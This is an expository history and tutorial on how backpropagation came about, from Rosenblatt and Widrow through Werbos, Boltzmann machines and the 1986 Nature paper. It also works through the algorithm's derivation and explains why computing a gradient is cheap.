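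The result holds for every possible setting of the output weights, so no rule for learning those weights could overcome it. But the theorem concerns what fixed middle units can represent when each receives only a limited part of the input, not whether some rule could train several layers. According to Olazaran, Minsky and Papert offered only an intuitive judgement on that question.

### Rosenblatt's back-propagating procedure

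By 1962 Rosenblatt had tried to train the first layer. He saw that this was difficult because hidden units have no target output. He also required that a hidden unit's error depend only on its own signals, its outgoing weights, and the errors of the units it feeds.

He then proved that no deterministic rule of this kind could be guaranteed to work. His example has two inputs, two hidden units and two output units, with equal starting weights. The hidden units always receive the same signals and the same corrections, so they stay identical, and the network can never make its two outputs differ. Rosenblatt concluded that the rule itself had to involve chance. But the example depends on the equal starting weights, and random ones avoid the problem without any randomness in the rule. Geoffrey Hinton recalled using Rosenblatt's argument against backpropagation when Rumelhart first described it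 to him in 1982.

Rosenblatt called his solution the "back-propagating error correction procedure". It invents a target for each hidden unit by looking at the output units that are wrong:

- If the hidden unit is on and is pushing a wrong output further in the wrong direction, the procedure tells it to turn off, with probability p₁.
- If it is off but would push a wrong output in the right direction, the procedure tells it to turn on, with probability p₂.
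- If it is off and would not help, the procedure still tells it to turn on, with a small probability p₃. This gets the network started and prevents it from losing units for good.

The perceptron rule then adjusts the weights into each hidden unit as if these instructions were real targets.

Rosenblatt proved that if a solution exists and the output weights are bounded, the procedure finds one with probability 1. This guarantee is weak because the proof relies on the network wandering until it reaches a set of hidden units that permits a solution, then staying there long enough for the output weights to find it. Rosenblatt acknowledged that changing every weight at random until the errors stopped would also succeed eventually, if the weights were bounded.

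His simulations were more encouraging. In one, networks with 20 hidden units learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They did worse with 50 frozen connections into each hidden unit than with four. When the procedure trained those 50 connections, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the networks did better than the ones with four.

Rosenblatt's procedure was unstable if the first layer changed too quickly. The hidden units would switch to a new arrangement while the output weights were still adjusting to the old one, even though the old one might have worked. He therefore made the first layer change more slowly. He also corrected the output weights first, and passed an error back only if that failed to fix it.

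The procedure also ignored the size of each outgoing weight and used only its sign, so a hidden unit with almost no influence on a wrong output was as likely to receive an instruction as one with a large influence. It also ignored how much the incoming weights would have to change to switch the unit on or off.

### Madaline

At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff chose which hidden units to change on that basis. Their Madaline ("many Adalines") had a trainable layer of threshold units called Adalines, each of which output 1 or −1. A fixed unit combined these outputs, for example by majority vote.

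Suppose five Adalines have weighted sums of 0.7, 0.4, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.5. Three of them vote −1, so the network outputs −1. If the target is 1, one vote has to change, and the rule picks the Adaline whose sum is −0.2 because it is closest to switching. It adjusts that unit's weights to push its output toward 1 and leaves the other four units alone. If four units had voted the wrong way, it would have adjusted the two closest to zero. Widrow and Lehr call this the minimal disturbance principle: correct the current error while changing as little as possible of what the network has already learned.

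The rule worked well in simulations, though it could get stuck, and showing the examples in a fixed order could make the weights cycle. But it depended on knowing how the output unit used each vote. In a majority vote, every unit counts equally, so switching any unit's vote has the same effect. If the second layer is also learning, the effect of switching a hidden unit's vote depends on weights that keep changing.

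Widrow tried to train both layers. Olazaran describes a procedure from 1962 that looked for the smallest set of changes in the first layer that would correct the output, and adjusted the second layer only if none worked. Widrow reported success with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but never found a general rule. He told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this failure was the main reason he gave up neural networks. He turned to adaptive antennas and signal filters, where his single-unit rule, already a form of gradient descent, worked very well.

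### Two ways around the missing target

Minsky had also built a learning machine, which he called the "jitters machine" and never published. According to Paul Werbos, it changed one variable at a time and measured the effect on performance, so each cycle estimated one derivative. This method needs no target for hidden units, and modern perturbation methods use the same idea. But a network with 784 weights, like the digit network described earlier, would need at least 784 cycles to estimate its gradient once. Werbos thought the machine's failure to learn turned Minsky against neural networks.

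Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, published in 1980, trained its hidden layers without using errors. Its units competed to respond to each part of an image, and the winners strengthened the connections from their active inputs. Each layer learned from the features that the previous layer had detected. The network repeated the same feature detectors across the whole image and pooled their responses, so a pattern could move slightly without changing the result, which addressed one of Rosenblatt's main complaints about his own perceptrons.

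The neocognitron showed that a network with several layers could learn useful features. But like the Hebbian rules it was based on, it had no signal from the output to guide the earlier layers toward the features the task needed.

### Why a step blocks the gradient

Rosenblatt and Widrow both wanted to know how changing a hidden unit would affect the error. Calculus can be used to work this out when the activation function is smooth, but with a step function, a small change almost always has no effect. Suppose a hidden threshold unit has a weighted sum of −0.2. If a small change in one weight raises the sum to −0.19, the unit still outputs 0 and the loss stays the same, so the derivative is zero. The same is true for every weight into every hidden unit, unless a sum is exactly at the threshold, where the derivative doesn't exist. Gradient descent would therefore never change the first layer.

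The same change raises a logistic unit's output from about 0.450 to 0.453. This difference passes through the outgoing weights and changes the loss. The sign of the change in loss shows whether to increase the weight, and its size shows how much the weight matters. Both depend on the size and sign of the outgoing weights and on the slope of the activation function, which is steepest when the sum is near zero. Rosenblatt had used only the signs of the outgoing weights, and Widrow had used only the distance from the threshold.

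In 1988 David Andes, at the US Naval Weapons Center, replaced the step functions in a later version of the Madaline rule with smooth functions. Widrow and his students recognised that the result was mathematically equivalent to backpropagation.

### Why did nobody make the units smooth?

Rosenblatt's 1962 book includes a chapter on units with continuous outputs, yet researchers were slow to adopt them. One explanation is that they believed real neurons were all-or-none. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proposed in 1943 that a neuron either fires or doesn't, so networks of neurons could be treated as logic. Werbos recalled that in the early 1970s he showed Minsky recordings of neurons firing in volleys of varying strength, which he saw as a reason to use smooth units. According to Werbos, Minsky replied that everybody knew a neuron produced 1s and 0s, and that nobody would believe two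 non-biologists who said otherwise.

This probably explains much about Rosenblatt, who described the perceptron as "first and foremost a brain model". It explains less about Widrow, who said he was doing engineering and not trying to copy nature. His choice makes more sense if researchers mainly thought of networks as devices for computing Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into yes-or-no outputs. A step function is the natural choice for the output unit of such a device. A hidden unit doesn't need to give a yes-or-no output, but using the same component everywhere may have seemed obvious.

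Minsky later gave two other reasons for dismissing backpropagation. He said that gradient descent usually gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the loss worse although better settings exist elsewhere, and that computers in 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Hinton also raised the objection about local minima in 1982. But this objection could only have led Rosenblatt or Widrow to reject the gradient for hidden units if they had considered it, and there is little sign that they did. People also tried Madaline even though it could get stuck too.

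Scarce computing is also only a partial explanation. It would certainly have limited what backpropagation could do in the 1960s, but Rosenblatt's group was already simulating networks with 50 hidden units and 500 connections into them. A network with two hidden units and nine adjustable numbers, including biases, can solve XOR, so the group could have tested backpropagation on small problems if someone had thought of it. The habit of using all-or-none units, whether it came from biology or from logic, seems the best explanation of why nobody thought of it.

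### Did one book end the research?

Olazaran shows that researchers were leaving neural networks before Minsky and Papert published the book that is popularly blamed for ending a flourishing field. Widrow's group had largely stopped work on them by the mid-1960s. So had a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), whose Minos machine resembled Madaline. Nils Nilsson, a member of the SRI group, wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of such a machine. As its funding ran out, the group moved to robotics and to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. Charles Rosen, who worked on both Minos and the later robotics project, told Olazaran that everybody had been aware of the problem of training more than one layer.

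Minsky may still have influenced these decisions before the book appeared. He had criticized perceptrons in print in 1961 and had advised the SRI group, and Olazaran thinks he probably encouraged its change of direction. Olazaran argues that symbolic AI had already won the contest for money and prestige before people came to see the book as proof that the approach was hopeless. The book probably made it harder to return to neural networks, but two of the leading groups had already left because they could not train hidden layers.

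## Why did researchers start from an objective instead of a rule?

Rosenblatt and Widrow tried to devise procedures for correcting hidden units directly. Backpropagation came from first choosing an objective, a measure of error, and then using calculus to work out how each weight affects it. Widrow and Hoff had already used this approach in 1960 to derive the learning rule for the Adaline, a single unit, but they never managed to extend it to two layers.

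### The Widrow–Hoff rule

An Adaline's output, 1 or −1, comes from a step that would normally block the gradient, so Widrow and Hoff measured the error before the step, on the weighted sum itself. For an example with inputs x and target T, the loss is

E = ½(w·x + b − T)²

where w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs and b is the bias. Raising the weight wⱼ slightly raises the sum by xⱼ times as much. The derivative of the loss with respect to wⱼ is therefore (w·x + b − T)xⱼ, and gradient descent changes the weights by

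Δw = −η(w·x + b − T)x

This is the Widrow–Hoff rule, the delta rule for a linear unit. To train the first Adaline, a person set a pattern on a 4 × 4 grid of switches, read the error from a voltmeter and turned knobs to adjust the weights.

Unlike the perceptron rule, the Widrow–Hoff rule keeps changing the weights after a correct answer. If the target is 1 and the sum is 0.1, the perceptron rule does nothing, but the Widrow–Hoff rule raises the sum because it is 0.9 too low. If the sum is 3, the Widrow–Hoff rule lowers it, even though the answer was already right, and this change can cause mistakes on other examples. Widrow wanted correct classifications and used squared error only as a convenient substitute.

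The objective is more helpful on a problem the unit can't solve. On XOR, the perceptron rule keeps changing the weights without ever settling. With a small learning rate, the Widrow–Hoff rule settles close to weights and a bias of zero, where the loss is ½ per example. A linear unit's loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate dips, so no other weights would give a lower loss. The unit still fails, but anyone watching the loss can see that more training won't help.

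Measuring the error before the step function works only at the output. A step function in a hidden unit still blocks the gradient for the weights that lead into that unit.

### The same calculation in other fields

Engineers outside neural network research already knew how to pass derivatives backward through a long chain of smooth operations. In 1960 Henry Kelley, an aerospace engineer, published a gradient method for improving flight paths. An aircraft's position and speed at each moment depend on their values just before and on how the pilot set the controls. The engineer wants to know how each control setting affects the final result, such as the distance from the destination.

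The calculation starts at the end of the flight. If you know how the objective depends on the aircraft's position and speed at one moment, you can work out how it depends on them a moment earlier, and on the control setting in between. Repeating this back to take-off gives the derivative of the objective with respect to every control setting. Backpropagation is the same calculation with layers in place of moments and weights in place of control settings.

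Seppo Linnainmaa reached the same calculation in his 1970 master's thesis, though he was studying rounding errors rather than trying to train anything. A computer rounds off the result of each operation, and he wanted to know how these small errors add up over a long computation. An error in an intermediate value changes the final result by roughly the size of the error times the derivative of the result with respect to that value, so he needed this derivative for every intermediate value. His method found them all in one backward sweep.

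*A brief history of deep learning*, a set of University of Waterloo lecture notes, credits several researchers in the 1960s with deriving backpropagation, Linnainmaa with implementing it, and Paul Werbos with first proposing it for neural networks. The mathematics for training hidden layers already existed, but someone had to see that a network could be made of smooth operations and that its weights could serve as the controls.

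### Werbos's attempts to publish

Werbos had the method by about 1971, as a graduate student at Harvard. He later said he got it by translating Freud into mathematics. Freud suggested that if A causes B, an association forms from A to B, and any emotional charge on B flows back to A in proportion to the charge and the strength of the association. If the charge is a derivative and the association is a weight, this is close to how backpropagation passes an error from one unit to another.

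Paul Werbos told his story to Anderson and Rosenfeld (1998) in *Talking nets*, a book of interviews with neural network researchers. He first offered the method as a paper for a computing course. His committee doubted that it would work and wanted him to prove some theorems first. One of the sceptics was the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho. Some people now say that backpropagation was invented in the textbook Ho wrote with Arthur Bryson.

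Werbos then proposed a thesis that included the Freudian theory. The committee called this unacceptable and told him to find a patron. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of the brain, said the work was either wrong or already done. Minsky refused because the units were not all-or-none, and the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin objected to describing the brain in terms of motive and purpose. So Werbos cut the proposal down to the method for training several layers. The committee agreed the method would work but said it was too trivial for a Harvard doctorate.

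The political scientist Karl Deutsch rescued Werbos by giving him an application for backpropagation. Deutsch had a theory of nationalism that a series of graduate students had failed to fit to real data. The standard statistical method was too slow, but backpropagation worked, and Werbos received his doctorate in 1974 for a thesis called *Beyond Regression*. Readers could not tell from the title that it was relevant to neural networks. Laveen Kanal, an expert on pattern recognition, accepted a copy in 1975 and lost it under other papers. In 1978 Werbos published an article that mentioned the method, but the appendix explaining it was left out because of page limits. He did not publish an account of how to use it for neural networks until 1982.

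Most of this account rests on Werbos's own memory about two decades later. Mind Matters' *How Marvin Minsky Inspired Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gives some support for the dates, since it lists a proposal for backpropagation that he submitted to Harvard in 1972. The committee's objections also seem less foolish given that he had a correct derivation to show them, but no network that had learned something impressive.

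### A local rule from an objective

The Boltzmann machine was the first objective-based method for hidden units to excite the researchers who later popularised backpropagation. Hinton worked out its learning rule in early 1983, partly because he was about to give a talk on noisy Hopfield networks and was terrified of having no learning algorithm to present. He and Sejnowski published it that year, and *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) gave the full derivation and tests.

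A Boltzmann machine is a Hopfield network with hidden units and random decisions. Each unit's activity is 0 or 1. A unit with total input S turns on with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so it usually turns on if S is large and positive but can occasionally do the opposite. The energy is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢ Oⱼ

counting each pair of units once. If the network runs for long enough, it reaches thermal equilibrium. The units keep switching on and off, but the probability of each overall state stays fixed, in proportion to e^(−E). States with low energy are therefore the most common.

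The objective is for the network, when it runs freely, to produce patterns on its visible units as often as they occur in the data. If P(V) is how often pattern V occurs in the data and P′(V) is how often the free-running network produces it, the mismatch is

G = Σ P(V) ln [P(V) / P′(V)]

G is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and positive otherwise.

To find the gradient, write P′(V) as a fraction. The top is the sum of e^(−E) over every state in which the visible units show V, and the bottom is the same sum over all states. Now raise the weight wᵢⱼ by a tiny amount δ. The energy falls by δ in every state where units i and j are both on and stays the same in the rest, so e^(−E) grows by a fraction δ in just those states. The bottom of the fraction therefore grows by δ times the probability that both units are on when the network runs freely. The top grows by δ times the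 probability that both are on when something holds the visible units at V. So

∂ ln P′(V)/∂wᵢⱼ = (probability both are on, given V) − (probability both are on, running freely)

Averaging over the patterns in the data gives ∂G/∂wᵢⱼ = −(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ), and gradient descent becomes

Δwᵢⱼ = η(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is how often both units are on while the network is shown data, and p′ᵢⱼ is how often they are both on without it.

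For example, a network might have two visible units, one connection and no biases. In the data, both units are on half the time, and each of the other three combinations occurs a sixth of the time. If the weight starts at zero, the network produces all four combinations equally often. The probability that both units are on is then 0.5 in the data (p) and 0.25 in the network (p′), so the weight rises. It stops at about 1.1, where the network produces all four combinations at the same rates as the data.

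The first half of the Boltzmann rule is the simple Hebbian rule, and the second half is the same rule with the sign reversed. The delta rule is also a difference between two Hebbian steps, but it requires a target for each unit it trains, whereas the Boltzmann rule applies unchanged to hidden units. Hinton (2024), in his Nobel lecture *Boltzmann Machines*, calls the two phases wake and sleep, and explains that the difference between them carries all the information about the other weights that is needed to update a given weight. Distant weights influence each unit through the network's ordinary activity as it settles.

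A learning rule could be local and still follow the gradient of an objective that involved the whole network. Hinton said in an interview with the software company Sana Labs (*Geoffrey Hinton*) that he and Sejnowski were both convinced this was how the brain worked, though he no longer thinks so.

### Why the Boltzmann machine was slow

Ackley and his co-authors tested the rule on the encoder problem. Two groups of four visible units can communicate only through two hidden units. In each example, only one unit in the first group and the matching unit in the second are on. The network has to learn a different two-digit code for each of the four cases.

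The network succeeded in all 250 tests, taking a median of 110 learning cycles. In each cycle it had to settle 16 times, eight with data and eight without, so a typical run needed about 1,760 settlings to learn four codes. A larger network, with eight units in each group and three hidden units, found all eight codes in only 16 of 20 runs of 4,000 cycles, and seven codes in the other four. Ackley and colleagues called the then-current version of the algorithm "very slow".

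Besides the settling, noise was a problem. The network has to estimate both probabilities by sampling, and the noise in each estimate carries over into the difference. Suppose the true values are 0.50 and 0.49. With 100 independent samples of each, the typical error in the difference is about 0.07, seven times the true difference. The encoder simulations used only the sign of the difference to change the weights, and that sign would be right only about 56 percent of the time. Getting it right 98 percent of the time would take about 20,000 samples of each. The problem gets worse as learning succeeds, because the two probabilities move closer together.

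Hinton also found that networks which had learned well could deteriorate if training continued, which he called "going sour". It took him weeks to find the cause. As the weights grew, the network took longer to reach equilibrium, until it could no longer do so in the time allowed. The samples were then drawn with the wrong probabilities, and the rule no longer followed the gradient. Making the weights decay slightly helped, but after more than a year of such fixes he concluded that the method was unlikely to give him what he wanted.

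### Rumelhart's rule and Hinton's objections

Rumelhart had arrived at backpropagation in 1982, before Hinton had the Boltzmann rule. He knew Widrow's delta rule and had read *Perceptrons*, and he wanted a general way to train more than one layer. As he recalled in 1993, in Anderson and Rosenfeld's *Interview with David E. Rumelhart*, he began by pretending the units were linear. A hidden unit's effect on the output error is easy to see in a linear network, because the unit's activity is multiplied by the weights that follow. He then replaced the linear units with smooth S-shaped ones, whose slopes determine how strongly a small change passes through. The result was the generalised delta rule, which turned out to be gradient descent.

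When Rumelhart described backpropagation, Hinton objected, following Rosenblatt, that hidden units that started out identical would stay identical, though small random starting weights prevent this. He also argued that the method was bound to get stuck in a local minimum and so wasn't worth investigating. Then he tested it for an effect that interested him. He expected that if learning something else disturbed a network's weights, the network would relearn its original task unusually fast. The backpropagation network didn't do this, but a Boltzmann machine later did, and he lost interest in backpropagation.

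Rumelhart wasn't fully committed either. Backpropagation took over a thousand steps to learn. At a meeting in Pittsburgh in 1983, he brought slides for talks on both backpropagation and competitive learning, and gave the one on competitive learning. Hinton dropped out as an author of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book he was preparing with Rumelhart and James McClelland. He told Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the field's history, that he had considered backpropagation "a silly idea" and Boltzmann machines the future.

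Sejnowski changed his mind more quickly. Rumelhart showed him backpropagation in 1983, while Sejnowski was still working on Boltzmann machines, and he found that it ran about ten times faster and was also more accurate if he let it run longer. The tenfold figure is a rough recollection, not a controlled measurement, but we would expect a large advantage because backpropagation calculates the gradient exactly for each example, without sampling or waiting for equilibrium. Sejnowski later used it for NETtalk, a network with 18,629 weights that learned to pronounce English text.

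Hinton returned to backpropagation in desperation after a year of trying to improve Boltzmann machines. By then his objection about local minima was much weaker, because Boltzmann machines got stuck too, as in the runs that found only seven of eight codes. He asked his students to program backpropagation, but they all refused, saying that real neurons cannot send each other real numbers. So he wrote the program himself over a weekend.

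His first test was the encoder problem with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. He looked in the hidden units' weights for the binary codes that a Boltzmann machine would have found. When he didn't see them, he assumed that backpropagation had failed. Then he checked the error, and it was zero. The hidden units had used intermediate values to represent the eight cases, which he hadn't anticipated.

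### What the 1986 paper showed

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote up backpropagation in 1985 and published it in *Nature* in 1986. They credited David Parker and Yann Le Cun with finding variants of it independently. Rumelhart later said that he had known nothing of Werbos's work. He thought backpropagation had been discovered independently several times, and that his own group's contribution was to realise what they could do with it. Hinton similarly told Mitchell that they hadn't invented backpropagation but had shown that it could learn representations.

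One of the paper's examples was detecting whether a row of six binary inputs is symmetrical about its centre. No single input says anything about this, so a network without hidden units can't solve it by adding up evidence. The network had two hidden units and learned the task in 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible inputs. Its solution is easy to check. The weights into one hidden unit were

14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

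Mirror-image positions have opposite weights, so every symmetrical pattern adds up to zero. The sizes of the weights on each side are roughly in the ratio 4 : 1 : 2, which gives each of the eight possible half-patterns a different sum, so only its mirror image can cancel it. For example, the total is 0 if the first and last inputs are on, but 17.8 if the first and fifth are on. The other hidden unit had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. An asymmetrical pattern therefore turns on one of the two hidden units, which switches the output off.

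The network trained on all 64 patterns, so this example could not test how it would handle new ones. The family-tree example included a small test of this kind. It used two families of 12 people, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to name the person or people who fit. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it on 100 of the 104 such facts for 1,500 sweeps, and it answered the other four correctly.

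Four test cases are very few, and the paper's stronger evidence is what the hidden units learned. The input had a separate unit for each person, so it didn't show whether two people were related or belonged to the same generation. Information about each person had to pass through six hidden units. One of these learned to distinguish the English from the Italians, another represented generation, and another represented the branch of the family. Most of the six ignored nationality, so the network represented each English person much like their Italian counterpart and could apply what it learned about one family to the other. Hinton told Mitchell that one of the journal's referees later said this example had persuaded him.

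"Learning representations by back-propagating errors" reported that networks rarely got stuck in bad local minima, except when they had barely enough connections for the task. It suggested that extra connections provide ways around the barriers that create these minima. The evidence came from small experiments and there was no proof, but it answered the objection about local minima well enough to make further experiments worthwhile.

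### The case for choosing the objective first

Gradient descent comes with a guarantee that none of the hand-designed procedures for hidden units had. If every weight changes by −η times its derivative, the loss changes by approximately

−η Σ (∂E/∂w)²

The approximate change in the loss is minus η, the step size, times the sum of the squared derivatives, so it can't be positive. If there are two weights with derivatives of 3 and −4, and η is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.25. The approximation holds only for small steps, and practical training often departs from it. For instance, the 1986 experiments also added a fraction of the previous change to each new one to speed up learning. Even so, the approximation gives a reason to expect a small correction to help, which Rosenblatt's procedure did not.

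The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network is arranged. Rosenblatt and Widrow each designed their procedures for a particular arrangement of threshold units, and changing the arrangement meant inventing new corrections. The 1986 paper required only units whose activation functions have a bounded slope. It also showed how to apply the method to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, without designing a separate learning rule. Running such a network for three steps is the same as passing signals through three layers that share one set of weights, so you can compute the gradient as usual and average it over the copies of each weight.

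With an objective, researchers can also tell whether learning has worked without knowing what the solution should look like. Hinton would probably have dismissed backpropagation again if he had judged it by whether it learned the codes he expected. He could see from the error that his expectation was wrong. Someone who designs a rule without an objective has to judge it by other means, such as whether it resembles biology or produces units that look sensible.

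Starting from an objective lets the user replace it and derive a new rule by the same method. Competitive learning and the BCM rule also turned out to optimise objectives, but these concern the inputs, and nobody can change them to suit a task without changing the rule. When the user chooses the objective, though, the network learns whatever lowers the loss, so a poorly chosen loss can lead it away from what the user wanted, as the Adaline's squared error sometimes did.

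### What they gave up

None of these advantages required a nonlocal rule. The Boltzmann machine had an objective, a gradient and hidden units, and each weight changed according to the behaviour of the two units it joined. Its units also behaved the same way in both phases, whereas backpropagation needs a backward pass that carries a different kind of signal from the forward pass. Hinton gives this as a reason why backpropagation is biologically implausible. Researchers gave up locality mainly because backpropagation was much faster.

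This was a loss for the people involved. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton had entered the field to find out how the brain stores memories. Their 1986 paper conceded that its procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains", but they hoped the results would encourage others to look for more realistic ways to do gradient descent. In the 1990s Hinton still found backpropagation less intellectually satisfying than Boltzmann machines because it lacked their probabilistic interpretation.

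He kept working on them and found a much faster version about 17 years later. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, hidden units have no connections to each other, so they reach equilibrium with the data after a single update. Contrastive divergence replaces the long free-running phase with a single reconstruction of the data from the hidden units. The rule compares how often pairs of units are on together before and after the reconstruction.

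A single hidden layer was not enough for recognising speech or objects, so in 2006 Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov stacked these machines, training each one on the hidden activities of the one below. They then started backpropagation from the resulting weights, and it learned much faster and needed fewer labelled examples. Between 2006 and 2011 this helped revive interest in networks with many layers. Researchers then found other ways to set the starting weights and stopped using the stacks. Hinton compares the stacks to an enzyme because they helped bring about the transition to deep learning and were not needed afterwards.

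## How does backpropagation work, and what does one gradient cost?

Backpropagation only computes the gradient, though people often use the word for the whole process of training a network. Gradient descent then uses the gradient to change the weights. Either can be used without the other. Minsky's jitters machine estimated derivatives without a backward pass, and many people who train large networks pass the gradient to Adam, which rescales each weight's step using running averages of its past derivatives. The distinction matters when judging waste, because each gradient could take very little computation while training still needs an enormous number of them.

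### Deriving the algorithm

The forward pass runs one training example through a layered network. It computes each unit's weighted sum, Sᵢ, and activity, Oᵢ, layer by layer, and stores both for the backward pass. The loss, E, is the squared error of the network's output.

Now suppose you could reach into the network and add a tiny amount to the weighted sum of unit i. The unit's back-propagated error, Bᵢ, is the rate at which the loss would fall:

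Bᵢ = −∂E/∂Sᵢ

The sum should be higher if Bᵢ is positive and lower if it is negative. If Bᵢ is close to zero, a small change to this unit will hardly affect the loss.

For an output unit, raising Sᵢ by a tiny amount ε raises the activity by f′(Sᵢ)ε, where f′ is the slope of the activation function. With squared error, the loss falls by Tᵢ − Oᵢ times the rise in activity. This gives the same error as in the delta rule:

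Bᵢ = (Tᵢ − Oᵢ) f′(Sᵢ)

A hidden unit j affects the loss only through the units it feeds. Raising Sⱼ by ε raises its activity by f′(Sⱼ)ε, which raises the sum of each unit i in the next layer by wᵢⱼ f′(Sⱼ)ε. Each of those increases lowers the loss by Bᵢ times its size. Adding them up gives

Bⱼ = f′(Sⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢⱼ Bᵢ

This formula computes one layer's errors from those of the next, so repeating it carries the error from the output back to the first hidden layer. It uses each weight in the opposite direction from the forward pass. This requirement, known as weight transport, is a common reason for considering the algorithm biologically implausible.

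The last step is to get from units to weights. Raising wᵢⱼ by ε raises Sᵢ by Oⱼε, so

∂E/∂wᵢⱼ = −Bᵢ Oⱼ

Gradient descent therefore changes the weight by ηBᵢOⱼ, the learning rate times the receiving unit's error times the sending unit's activity. If a step uses several examples, the program computes a gradient for each and averages them.

In the digit network, the backward pass computes five output errors, then 16 errors for the second hidden layer and 16 for the first. Passing the errors back takes 336 multiplications by weights, and multiplying errors by activities takes another 784, one for each weight. The forward pass also takes 784, so computing the gradient takes about 1,900 multiplications, not counting the slopes.

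These formulas also show that a weight learns slowly if the sending unit is almost inactive or the receiving unit is on a flat part of its activation function (*Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, "How the backpropagation algorithm works"). The slopes multiply from layer to layer. The logistic function's slope is never more than 0.25, so an error passed back through ten logistic layers shrinks to less than a millionth of its size unless large weights make up for it. This is one reason networks with many layers were hard to train.

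### An example with two weights

Consider a chain with one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1 and the first weight, w₁, is 0.5. The hidden unit's activation function is tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The second weight, w₂, is 2, the output unit is linear, and the target is 0. The forward pass gives:

- Hidden activity: tanh(0.5 × 1) = 0.462
- Output: 2 × 0.462 = 0.924
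- Loss: ½ × (0 − 0.924)² = 0.427

The output is too high, so its error is 0 − 0.924 = −0.924. The derivative for w₂ is minus this error times the hidden activity, 0.924 × 0.462 = 0.427. (The loss has the same value only because of the numbers chosen here.)

The hidden unit's error is the output error times w₂ times the slope of tanh. The slope is one minus the square of the activity, or 0.7864, so the hidden error is 0.7864 × 2 × (−0.9242) = −1.454. The input is 1, so the derivative for w₁ is 1.454. A small change to w₁ therefore affects the loss more than three times as much as the same change to w₂.

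Both derivatives are positive, so gradient descent lowers both weights. The simple Hebb rule raises both, because every activity in the chain is positive. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of each gives:

| | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.500 | 2.000 | 0.924 | 0.427 |
| After gradient descent | 0.355 | 1.957 | 0.666 | 0.222 |
| After simple Hebb | 0.546 | 2.043 | 1.017 | 0.517 |

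Gradient descent cuts the loss almost in half, while the Hebb rule, which ignores the target, makes it about a fifth worse.

### Why the sweep runs backward

A network is a chain of functions, and calculus lets you differentiate a chain from either end. Backpropagation computes the gradient after the forward pass, starting from the output. *Why Backprop Goes Backward* (Gundersen, 2018) explains that a unit's effect on the loss depends on the effects of the units downstream of it, so the algorithm has to compute those first.

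One could compute a weight's derivative without working backward by tracing every route from the weight to the loss, multiplying the weights and slopes along each route, and adding the products. In the digit network, each first-layer weight has 80 routes to the loss, through 16 units and then five. If the signal instead had to cross ten later layers of 1,000 units each, there would be 10³⁰ routes. Backpropagation gets the same sum without listing the routes, because it computes each unit's error once and reuses it for every earlier unit.

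Derivatives can also be computed efficiently by working forward, using forward-mode differentiation. For one weight, you compute layer by layer how fast each unit's activity changes as that weight changes. At the output, this gives the exact derivative for that weight, but you have to start again for the next one. Backpropagation is a case of reverse-mode differentiation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, explains that the computation required by forward mode grows with the number of inputs to a function, while that required by reverse mode grows with the number of outputs.

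In training, the inputs that matter are the weights, which may number in the billions, and the only output is the loss, so reverse mode takes far less computation than forward mode. Forward mode would take less for a program with one adjustable number and a thousand outputs. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that forward mode also doesn't need to store intermediate results.

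### The cheap gradient principle

Computing all the derivatives of a function takes only a small constant times as much computation as evaluating the function, however many derivatives there are. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this observation to Phil Wolfe in 1982 and cites Andreas Griewank for its name, the cheap gradient principle. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen proved a version of it in 1983.

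An example from Bert Speelpenning shows why computing n derivatives can take much less than n times the work of computing the function. Suppose a function multiplies 1,000 numbers together, which takes 999 multiplications. Its derivative with respect to any one of them is the product of the others. Computing each derivative separately would take 998 multiplications, or 998,000 in total. But these products share most of their factors, and a backward sweep needs only two multiplications for each one in the original calculation. The function and all its derivatives together therefore take about 3,000 multiplications.

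Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) give a short proof of the general case in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*. Any program is a sequence of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, each with only a few inputs. The backward sweep visits each link between an operation and one of its inputs once, and does a fixed amount of work there. The number of links is at most a constant times the number of operations, so the total work in the sweep is too.

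Estimates of the constant vary, partly because people count different things. Baur and Strassen's constant is 3, but they counted only multiplications and divisions in which neither number is fixed in advance. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* gives an upper limit of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives about 4 to 5 in many cases.

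If a network has a billion weights and its forward pass takes a millisecond, computing one gradient by nudging each weight in turn and measuring the loss would take a billion and one forward passes, or more than 11 days. Backpropagation would compute the gradient in about three milliseconds.

Nudging is also less accurate. In the two-weight example, raising w₁ by 0.001 and measuring the change in the loss gives a derivative of 1.4543 instead of the true 1.4537. A smaller nudge reduces this error, but if the nudge is too small, rounding errors swamp the change in the loss.

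The principle applies only when every operation in the program has a derivative that is quick to compute, so it doesn't cover a loss that comes from a physical measurement or from a simulator whose code is unavailable. It also doesn't extend to second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes and would help in choosing better steps. With n weights there are n² second derivatives, and Gasnikov and colleagues note that computing them all takes about n times as long as computing the function. A network with a billion weights would have too many to store.

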